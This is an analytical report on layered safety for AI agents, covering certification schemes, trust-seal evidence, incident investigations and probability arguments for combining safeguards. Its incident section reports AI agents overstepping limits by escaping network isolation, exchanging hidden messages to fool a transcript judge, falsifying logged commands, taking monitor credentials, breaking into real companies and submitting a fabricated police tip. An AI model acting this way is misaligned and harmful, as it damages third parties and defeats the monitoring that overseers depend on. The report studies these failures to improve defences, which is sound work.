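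Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, reports that for these tests auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, not just policies, and that the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts. If an agent resisted all of 3,000 independent prompts, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of the same kind was below 0.1%. Other attacks could still succeed far more often, as they did against one of the text filters that Alotaibi and colleagues tested.

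Zeltser warns that vendors can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone. The society controls listed in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* require vendors to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse. A vendor could therefore meet the requirement by documenting a guardrail, without showing that it has stopped an attack.

The vendor also decides which agent to certify, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". Schellman, the first accredited auditor, reports that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. That would make it harder for vendors to certify only their safest products, but a buyer still has to check that the certificate covers the agent, tools and model version the vendor is offering.

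### Holding several certificates

The four schemes cover different things, so a company could reasonably want more than one. Zeltser advises buyers of AIUC-1-certified agents to ask about ISO/IEC 42001 too, because AIUC-1 concerns the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 the management system around it. This argument is sound, but it only addresses coverage.

A second certificate may miss the same failures as the first. BSI, the British standards organisation, audits operational controls for AIUC-1 and is also accredited to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, so a company could hire it for both. BSI would ask different questions in each audit, but it might read the same policy documents and interview the same managers. If those documents described a control that engineers had switched off, both audits could miss that it was off. Hiring two audit firms would reduce this risk but not remove it, since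 both might rely on the same documents.

The schemes also differ in how quickly they respond to change. Suppose the shop's supplier replaces the agent's model a day after the quarterly AIUC-1 test. On the ordinary schedule, the new model could handle refunds for about three months before its first test. Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly result. The Profile would respond sooner in principle, because a material change can void it immediately. But somebody has to notice and report the change, which may be difficult if the supplier updates the model without telling the shop.

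### Who pays the assessor

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites the security specialist Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took fees from the companies they rated and some ratings were too generous. Vendors also choose their own auditors, who may hope to win repeat business by being quick and easy to work with.

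The founders reply that their insurance business pushes them toward stricter certification, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a serious answer, since a company that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to find them first, whereas rating agencies didn't insure the bonds they rated.

The strength of that reason depends on the insurance. A company that pays claims from its own funds has more to lose than one that earns commission by selling another insurer's policies. The incentive is also weak for vendors that buy no policy and for harm to outsiders that the policy excludes. An insurer can even profit from covering unsafe agents if it charges enough for the risk. Published figures for claims on certified agents, and for how much of each claim AIUC pays, would make the founders' argument easier to assess.

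Outside supervision could also make AIUC-1 less dependent on AIUC's own authority. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports that in October the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The AICPA also governs SOC 2, a widely used report on companies' security controls. Its involvement could help, particularly if it can discipline careless auditors.

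In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, AIUC itself recommended that functionally independent people review important uses of AI. It also called for reviewers to reach conclusions about each specific deployment and update them as needed. A fixed annual certificate for a vendor's product wouldn't fully meet that standard, because each customer may connect the agent to different tools.

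### Evidence from website trust seals

Website trust seals can be used to test how certification relates to actual behaviour. In the late 1990s, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine began certifying websites, which could then display a seal to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most popular websites.

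Edelman measured the sites' behaviour with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them. The software entered a different email address into each form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests.

| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy certified sites | Untrustworthy sites without that seal |
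|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for popularity and type of site, and also among sites with forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than simple pages did.

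Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, a dishonest site may have more reason to buy it than an honest site that customers already trust. A certificate should make an informed customer more confident only if

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy).

TRUSTe had certified about 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites but 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A customer who knew these figures should have become slightly more suspicious on seeing a TRUSTe seal.

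The problem also grew over time. None of the 61 sites with a TRUSTe seal in July 1998 later proved untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites with one in January 2006. Edelman suggests that trustworthy early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites later benefited from. These figures are rough because he had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

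#### Why did BBBOnLine do better?

TRUSTe charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000, so charging the certified company can't by itself explain the difference. Edelman points to how each organisation checked applicants. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own statements, while BBBOnLine required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

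The evidence for BBBOnLine is much weaker than the evidence against TRUSTe. Three of the sites BBBOnLine certified were untrustworthy, when the ordinary rate would predict about seven. Among sites with forms or downloads, those it certified were estimated to be less trustworthy than the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Its careful checking was also slow, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

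#### Objections to the study

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims could be consistent with Edelman's data, because a site might improve to earn the seal and still be worse than average. His comparison shows which sites held seals but doesn't measure how certification changed them.

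Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's standard didn't restrict, such as advertising software and the number of emails a site sent. A site that sent hundreds of emails a week could meet the standard and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so TRUSTe's assessors may not have missed anything their standard required them to find. The seal probably covered less than customers expected, and a buyer who reads an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a judgement on an agent risks the same misunderstanding.

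#### How well the comparison fits AI agents

AIUC-1 resembles the seals because vendors pay for certification and buyers can't easily observe how an agent behaves. But it also requires technical tests, so it is stricter than TRUSTe, which relied on self-assessment. Corporate buyers also have an advantage over ordinary shoppers because they can request the audit report, ask what it covers and run their own tests before signing a contract.

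The trend at TRUSTe may be the most useful warning for AIUC-1, which is still young. Its first customers may be unusually careful companies that want to demonstrate their controls. Good results from them wouldn't show how well the certificate will work once buyers demand it and less careful vendors need it to compete.

### Measuring the benefit for agents

Zeltser and Biometric Update describe what assessors examine, but neither compares the failure rates of certified and uncertified agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners support their advice on identity with hypothetical scenarios, and do not report how many harmful actions identity checks catch that behavioural checks miss.

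The benefit of an identity check would depend heavily on the kind of attack. Suppose attackers make 1,000 harmful calls, of which 100 use forged or expired credentials and 900 come from genuine agents that have read planted instructions. An identity check could catch at most the first 100. If a model judge already caught 90 of those, the check would add at most 10. But if the 100 calls were requests for ordinary $80 refunds, they might look harmless to the judge, and the check could add nearly all of them.

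Researchers could evaluate a certificate by giving certified and uncertified agents the same tasks, with hidden tests that the certifier had never used. They could also test each certified agent as it was before its vendor applied for certification. The first comparison would show whether certified agents are safer. The second would help show whether certification made them safer or safer vendors were more likely to apply.

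## Incidents: which layers failed and which caught the problem

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks a piece of software to retrieve a secret code called a flag. Other AI companies then searched their own records and found more break-ins. The investigations cover all the layers around each agent, including how people responded to alarms, which most experiments on one or two layers leave out.

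### Two alarms at OpenAI

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it switched off the classifiers that block risky cyber work in its products. The agents also ran without auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions. Safety therefore depended mainly on isolation. The agents had no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. But they needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package server, and many runs used the same credential for it.

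According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began leaving notes for one another on the package server in May. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. They advised that the run didn't need to stop.

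The server broke down under the agents' activity on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so the company rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents used another flaw to get back on the internet. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly, but the agent bypassed them by going through the package server.

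From 11 to 13 July, agents used credentials that users had left exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to copy four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. It announced this on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and this time responders began stopping the runs within six hours. The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, separate from the one on Hugging Face. Responders linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI's timeline contains no alert about that attack while it was happening.

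The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came 22 days apart and differed most in the response they received. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs. A miss rate calculated from these events would depend on whether 27 June counts as a miss, because the monitor caught the activity but the run continued. Yang's "review" verdicts raise the same problem, since they offer protection only if a person then stops the action.

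OpenAI has since tried out the missing layers. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. The production system prompt and software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than 99%. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

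These results suggest that the missing layers would have helped, but OpenAI calls the first two results preliminary. It also tested auto-review only on recorded runs and already knew what behaviour to look for. Paging someone helps only if they then stop the run, and the June alert didn't lead anyone to do that. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

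### A check that did not exist

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they worked out how to calculate the correct flags without attacking the target software. ExploitGym's outcome check would have accepted those flags, because it tested only whether a flag was correct. But the agents expected a model judge to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating.

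About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to fool a transcript judge they mistakenly believed was checking them, and about 700 joined the attack on another company. The outcome check would have missed the cheating, and the agents' belief in a second check gave them a reason to attack. An operator who adds a real transcript judge should therefore test whether agents try to deceive or tamper with it, as well as whether it catches more cheating.

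### One wrong setting at a testing partner

After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic began checking its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, in six of which a model broke into real organisations. The tests used environments from Irregular, an outside testing company. Each prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

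In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding the company was real.

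The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, a day after it started looking, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

The wrong network setting undermined several layers at once. Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring, a step it considered safe only in a properly contained environment. The models still had their safety training, but the prompt gave them a false reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Adding another layer that also assumed the environment was contained would have helped little. A simple test of whether the machines could reach the internet might have prevented all three incidents.

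The false prompt explains only part of what happened. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. Its later assessment, which identified biased reasoning and recklessness as recurring problems, fits the Opus runs better.

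### The false police tip

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. An automated test had the model make up tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on the test. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. A gate that enforced every instruction might still have let the tip through, unless it classed a false tip as destructive.

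The police department's spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Engadget's *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* reports that if the filter had failed, a person would still have reviewed the tip before anyone followed it up. That reviewer might have found the tip hard to dismiss, because it was vague and gave little to check.

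Anthropic found other cases in the same review of transcripts. In one, Mythos 5 obtained an access token from a state agency's website to get data without paying the usual fee, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. OpenAI apologised in September after one of its agents hacked an Australian government health data portal, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police*. The article doesn't describe the layers around that agent, so the table below leaves the case out.

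### The layers compared

"Silent" in the table means that a layer was running but neither stopped the failure nor led anyone to notice it.

| Layer | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three break-ins | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | Production system prompt absent | Misconfigured: ruled out internet access that existed and set no limits on targets | Misconfigured: did not cover forms |
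| Network isolation | Present, but agents defeated it | Misconfigured | Absent: the test used live websites |
| Classifiers that block misuse | Absent | Absent | Not reported |
| Live monitoring | Alert on 27 June, but the run continued; successful on 19 July, after the break-in | Absent | Not reported |
| Outcome check | Silent: tested only the flag | Not reported | Not reported |
| The model's own judgement | Silent: about 700 agents joined the attack | Successful in one incident, after the break-in | Silent |
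| Later review of transcripts | Used to reconstruct the incident | Successful after up to about three months | Successful after 72 days |
| Outside parties | Successful: Hugging Face contained the attack | PyPI successful after about an hour; two victims silent | Successful: spam filter |

The absent layers, such as a classifier that nobody switched on, are evidence about the developers' choices rather than about how well those layers work. The clearest example of a silent layer is ExploitGym's outcome check. It can't distinguish a legitimate flag from a stolen one, so it failed as Huang's theorem predicts.

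### Catches by outsiders

In all three cases, a defence outside the developer's stack stopped something the developer's layers had let through. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, Hugging Face contained the attack on its servers, and the spam filter blocked the tip. None of these defences depended on the developer's network settings, credentials or assumptions about the test, so a mistake in any of those couldn't disable them.

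Outside defences can fail too. One of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package belonged to a security company, whose scanner installs new packages to look for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The package stole credentials from the company, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

An outsider can also catch a problem without the developer finding out. PyPI took down the package within about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only when it read the transcripts in July. The spam filter caught the tip, but the test that had produced it continued until late September. A developer could shorten this delay by labelling its agents' traffic with a contact address, which would also let recipients refuse the traffic.

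### Shared suppliers, services and records

Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's Gemini model entered three real organisations in May 2026. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares this case with those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini guessed a password for one organisation and found credentials for the other two in public code. According to Google's public statements, which are the main source, the model stopped in all three instances, but only after gaining access.

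In both the Google and Anthropic cases, the test environment had an unintended internet connection and included a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. Raftari cautions that the public evidence doesn't establish that the two cases had the same technical cause. Still, a tester's mistakes can affect two developers that both hire it, however different their models are. Engadget reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot also had misconfigured test environments, but doesn't name a testing partner for either.

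At OpenAI, the barrier around each agent and the separation between agents both depended on the package server. Agents used it to reach the internet, communicate across runs and share stolen credentials. On 19 July, less than three hours after that day's alert, agents also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Isolation and monitoring can fail together if agents that break out of isolation can then interfere with the monitor.

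Model judges, reasoning monitors and later reviewers may also all depend on transcripts. The agents found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small-scale use of this method in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. METR's remit didn't include verifying the claims in OpenAI's report, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

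### Raftari's lessons

Raftari's lessons fit this evidence well. He argues that "no internet access" counts as a control only if someone measures it before and during each run. He also wants a separate check on which systems an agent may touch, so that an agent isn't automatically allowed to attack whatever it finds when isolation fails. Such a check could have stopped the attacks on real companies in the Anthropic incidents even with the network open, if it compared addresses and not just company names.

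Raftari also treats impossible tasks as a security problem. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. He would let an agent report that it is blocked and stop. This could reduce the number of breakout attempts, which would help even if every layer still missed the same share of them.

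Raftari's account of monitoring fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. In his view, both companies failed to act on evidence by interrupting the run or investigating further. That describes OpenAI's response to the June alert, but Anthropic had no live monitoring in the runs that broke into companies, and nobody had searched the records for break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure. An operator in OpenAI's position needs clear rules for stopping a run, while one in Anthropic's position first needs a person or system to monitor it.

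Raftari also warns that several controls offer little extra protection if they depend on the same service or credential. The package server is an example. He proposes a five-layer remedy, the Boundary Assurance Stack, which has not yet been tested experimentally.

### How often the layers fail

Anthropic's six runs are about 1 in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. That total includes runs in which the model may never have tried to reach a real system, so the ratio isn't a miss rate. The figure also undercounts break-ins. According to Raftari, the review left out some sessions and so missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic disclosed that incident on 9 September.

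OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. Calculating how often a layer failed also requires the number of harmful attempts it stopped, which companies rarely publish. OpenAI's network controls blocked a connection on 9 July, and the company mentions this because the agent later got out another way. If the agent had given up, the blocked connection might never have been made public.

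Most of the evidence comes from the companies whose layers failed. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR states that it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active. Anthropic has agreed to a METR review of its own incidents, initially for eight weeks.

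The cyber tests ran with reduced safeguards, so they are a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary use. Lu and Bengio (2026, *AI Safety*) describe a case closer to everyday work. An Australian man was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent, which ran on Claude, whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check whether a customer had permission to cancel someone else's place. It removed the first person on the list, which moved its user up to third.

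An outcome check on the man's position would have recorded an improvement. He noticed what the agent had done and immediately asked it to restore the other customer's place, but it couldn't.

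## Written arguments that combine the layers into one safety claim

Incident reports explain how layers failed, but an operator has to decide in advance whether a whole stack is safe enough. To do so, the operator needs an argument that combines the evidence about separate layers into one claim. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey research on agent safety in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* and propose four tiers of protection. Koch and Wellbrock, Raftari, and Lu and Bengio also propose architectures.

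| Architecture | Layers | Support for the claim that the layers complement one another |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Checks before deployment, safety training, controls while the agent runs, analysis afterwards | Definition: each tier has its own class of failure |
| Koch and Wellbrock | Evaluation, governance, orchestration, assurance | Definition: each layer answers its own question |
| Raftari's Boundary Assurance Stack | Defined scope with a safe exit, minimal tools and permissions, containment, monitoring, response | Analogy with incidents at three companies |
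| Lu and Bengio | Supervision by a separate model, control software, independent verification, monitoring, shared records | Incidents, and a citation for defence in depth |

None of these proposals measures how often its layers miss the same failure.

Qi and colleagues write that each tier addresses a different class of failure and also compensates for gaps in the others. The second claim requires some overlap, because if safety training and runtime controls dealt with entirely different failures, neither could catch what the other missed. Qi and colleagues also describe how checks can fail together when an agent reviews its work with the same model that did the work, because the review can confirm the original mistake.

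Koch and Wellbrock separate evaluation (what happened), governance (what should happen), orchestration (what may happen now) and assurance (how someone can prove it later). These definitions make the layers complementary, because a record of what happened can't replace a rule about what should happen. Koch and Wellbrock also claim that the four layers can fail independently, and illustrate this with an invented purchasing agent. In one variant, the agent relies on an outdated record and sends an order to an unapproved supplier. They say governance and orchestration both fail in this case, while the task looks complete.

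Their framework is more useful for deciding where a requirement belongs. A rule suits a gate if software can detect the event before it happens, decide whether it complies and intervene in time. A gate can enforce "Purchases above a set amount need approval" but not "Supplier rankings should be fair", because people disagree about what is fair. The framework assigns the fairness requirement to human review and later audits.

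Lu and Bengio base their argument on the 2026 incidents and cite the *International AI Safety Report*, of which Bengio is the first author, for the principle of defence in depth. The incidents show that existing layers failed, but not that the proposed ones would have worked. One part of the design, a silent monitor, directly addresses shared causes of failure. It receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent can't write to it or change what it reports. The other checks mostly act through the same control software, so a fault there could disable several of them.

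Raftari specifies an experiment that could measure the layers' combined effect. The experiment would add the layers to a test system one at a time and then together, and count unauthorised actions. He accepts that the added complexity would be hard to justify if conventional controls did as well at lower cost.

### Scoring a whole stack

Raftari suggests scoring six parts of a stack from 0 to 1, then taking the lowest score or, if failures are roughly independent, the product of the scores. Suppose each score is the probability that a part works, and all six are 0.9. The lowest score is 0.9 and the product is 0.53. But if any one part could stop a failure alone, and the parts failed independently, the probability of stopping it would be 0.999999.

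The right rule for combining scores depends on whether every part has to work or one is enough. When every part has to work, the lowest score is the best possible case for the whole system, although Raftari describes it as a conservative choice. Six parts that each fail 10% of the time would all work together only 40% of the time if their failures never overlapped.

### Adding risks and multiplying successes

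Layers with different duties all have to work. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong customer in at most 1% of runs, skips the customer's confirmation in at most 2% and breaks the refund limit in at most 3%. In 1,000 runs, that is at most 10, 20 and 30 runs. Even if no run breaks two rules, at most 60 runs have a violation:

P(any violation) ≤ 1% + 2% + 3% = 6%.

This bound doesn't assume independence. Overlap can only reduce the total, to 3% if the violations all fall in the same 30 runs.

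Huang shows that the uncertainties add up too. If each of the three limits holds with 95% confidence, the combined limit of 6% holds with at least 85% confidence. To guarantee 95% overall this way, the shop would need about 98.3% confidence in each.

The shop could instead multiply success rates:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.941.

Multiplying the rates is exact if each one is conditional on the earlier ones. Out of 1,000 runs, the agent pays the right customer in 990. It gets confirmation in 98% of those 990, or about 970, and stays within the limit in 97% of those 970, or about 941. If 0.98 and 0.97 are instead rates across all runs, multiplying them relies on the assumption that the three outcomes are independent.

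The product gives a risk of 5.9%, barely below the 6% from addition. When risks are this small, measuring conditional rates gains little unless the violations overlap heavily. Multiplying the three risks themselves would give six in a million, but that calculation applies to independent checks for the same failure.

### The three-layer proposal

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* on the conditional product. It is a position paper and includes no experiments. Its main example is a care-home robot that a caregiver asks to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed.

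- The **user layer** checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's request, the home's policies and ethical rules before the robot observes its surroundings. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The **operational layer** checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot has approval to act. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor.
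- The **functional layer** controls the robot's movements as they happen. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

Each layer has a contract: if a stated assumption holds, the layer delivers a guarantee with some probability. The user layer's guarantee supplies the operational layer's assumption, whose guarantee in turn supplies the functional layer's. The probability that all three guarantees hold is

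P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O).

With illustrative figures, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857.

The rest of the example is inconsistent with that result. Bensalem and colleagues also set the layers' overall success rates at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and assume that each pair fails together in 2% of runs and all three in 0.4%. Those figures give an exact answer of 0.826. The two answers should be equal, but the conditional figures imply that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3% of runs instead of 2%.

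One of their formulas also gives a lower bound on safety that is too high. It starts from the additive limit and adds back the overlap between each pair of layers, which gives 0.830. This is higher than the exact value of 0.826 because the formula counts runs as safe when all three layers fail. An operator who used the bound as a guaranteed minimum could overstate the system's safety.

Bensalem and colleagues also claim that strengthening one layer can't compensate for weakness in another. In their example, the operational layer's success rate falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and raising the other two to 0.99 doesn't restore the original bound of 0.77. If the rate fell only to 0.85, however, the same improvements would raise the bound to 0.83, so the bound can improve even when one layer becomes less reliable.

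### Does safety require three layers?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that three separately certified stages are required because of when information becomes available. Under their conditions, a system must check permission before observing the world, check the world once it can observe it, and check movement as it happens. They argue that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either breaks one of these conditions or hides the three stages inside one component.

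This is partly sound, because some checks have to wait. For example, nobody can verify in the morning that a corridor will be empty in the afternoon. Huang's theorem about runs that look alike uses the same reasoning, which supports coverage.

The argument for exactly three layers is weaker. Bensalem and colleagues count a single program that performs all three checks in turn as three hidden layers, so it can't be a counterexample. They do have a practical reason to want visible boundaries between layers, because an assessor can then test each stage separately. But this only supports having three checks that an assessor can inspect, and a single program could provide those.

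Requiring permission before any observation is also too strict for many agents. The refund agent can't tell whether a customer is entitled to money until it looks up the order. Bensalem and colleagues justify the requirement by saying that physical actions are hard to reverse. In the shop, the payment is the action that is hard to reverse, so a single gate could check the order and the policy together just before it. The shop might still want an earlier check on who may read the order.

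A refund also involves no continuous movement, so the functional layer would have little to control. For teams of agents, Bensalem and colleagues themselves propose another layer that traces instructions back to a person with authority. The number of layers therefore depends on which facts matter and when they become available.

They also argue that merging the operational and functional layers would leave one factor in the product undefined, because approval of conditions would keep changing as the robot moved. This is a problem for their formula, but a robot that continually rechecked its surroundings wouldn't necessarily be less safe. Its operator could measure how often the robot broke any rule, without dividing the result into three factors.

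### Estimating the probabilities

Even a correct formula needs reliable inputs. Bensalem and colleagues explain that standard statistical guarantees assume independent samples, but each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps. Some methods work despite this dependence, but nobody has yet extended them to a chain of different layers with runs of varying length.

Uncertainty also builds up across the chain. If each of the three factors in the robot example could be off by 2 percentage points, the product could be between 0.80 and 0.91. If the developer replaces the underlying model, all the factors need new estimates.

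Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a physical model of the robot that shares nothing with the language model, so that a shared model does not become a common cause of failure. They also suggest using different language models in different layers, but expect the layers' failures to remain somewhat correlated because leading models share much of their training data and every layer processes the same plan. They regard the formulas as a target for certification rather than something an assessor could certify today.

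### Why a limit on task failure isn't enough

Suppose the shop has shown that its agent fails to complete at most 1% of refunds. The agent could still pay the right amounts and pass the outcome check in at least 99% of runs, while breaking the rule in every run by skipping the customer's confirmation. Huang proves more generally that a limit on either task failures or violations gives no useful limit on the other unless some relation between them is known.

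The missing figure is the share of runs that pass the outcome check but break the rule. If an audit limits that share to 2%, then

violations ≤ 1% task failures + 2% violations among all runs that pass = 3%.

The 2% is a share of all runs. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, the total holds with at least 90% confidence. Repeating the outcome check, or training a monitor to predict its results, doesn't provide the missing figure.

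This sum is useful only when task failures are rare, because it treats every failed task as a possible violation. For the contract rule in the telecom runs, it would allow for violations in 253 of 456 runs, but the agent broke the rule in 30. An operator who can check every run for the rule should count the violations directly.

### Huang's ledger

Huang proposes a ledger that lists each obligation with the system it applies to and the evidence that would satisfy it. An obligation may require an exact guarantee, a clean result on a named set of tests, or a limit on risk for a specified range of use. It counts as established if the evidence meets that requirement, addressed if a suitable method exists but the evidence falls short, and unaddressed if no method in use can supply the evidence.

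| Obligation in the telecom study | Evidence required | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rules, such as identifying the customer before changing an account | No violations on the test set | Established for that set |
| Thirteen rules, including the contract rule | No violations on the test set | Addressed, not established |
| The contract rule, with a gate | Exact guarantee | Established if every call passes through the gate and it keeps the earlier records |
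| All the rules together | Limit on risk in deployment | Unaddressed |
| Never restore a line whose contract has really ended | Exact guarantee | Unaddressed, because no check can see the true contract |

The study's "established" label can rest on weak evidence, because it required only one run in which a rule applied, provided that no run broke it. In practice, each of the seven rules applied in at least 83 runs, but 83 runs without a violation aren't enough to rule out a 3% violation rate with 95% confidence.

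The wording of a rule also matters. One established rule requires the agent to check data usage before selling more data. The agent followed this rule even in the run where it read that the customer had plenty of data left and sold the top-up anyway.

Adding a method never increases the number of unaddressed obligations on a fixed list, but discovering a new obligation can increase it. The ledger then looks worse even though the operator knows more. A buyer who compares ledgers only by their number of unaddressed entries could therefore favour the operator who looked less carefully.

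### Why a gate's guarantee doesn't transfer

In the ledger, an agent with a gate and the same agent without one are separate systems. The gated system can have an exact guarantee for the contract rule even though the ungated agent often breaks that rule. The guarantee no longer applies if an operator switches the gate off.

Evidence doesn't automatically transfer in the other direction either. Suppose the shop's ungated agent skips confirmation in 1% of runs, and the shop then adds a gate that blocks every refund above $500. The shop can't add the gate's 0% to the 1% and claim a total risk of 1%, because the 1% describes the agent without the gate. With the gate, the agent might respond to a refusal by splitting the refund into smaller payments and skipping the confirmation for each.

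Testing the agent with the gate running would settle the question. The shop can also calculate a rough limit if the gate has no effect until it refuses a call. Runs without a refusal are then the same as before, so

skipped confirmations with the gate ≤ 1% + share of runs with a refusal.

If the gate refuses a call in 2% of runs, the agent skips confirmation in at most 3%.

### Assurance cases and defeaters

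An assurance case, or safety case, is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and links each one to evidence and assumptions. The shop's case might rest on the gate's rules, the judge's test results and the records of the agent's identity.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim may be false or a step in the argument may not hold. In their Assurance 2.0 approach, the computer scientists John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield make defeaters part of the safety case. The people responsible for the case investigate each defeater. If they can refute it, they record it with their answer for later reviewers, who may challenge that answer. If they can't, they have to repair the argument, weaken the claim or justify accepting the remaining risk. This helps counter the tendency of safety case writers to look mainly for supporting evidence.

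A related method, eliminative argumentation, builds the whole case by listing reasons why the main claim could be false and ruling them out.

| Claim in the shop's case | Defeater | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The gate blocks every refund above $500 | A second payment tool bypasses the gate | A test of every route to the payment system |
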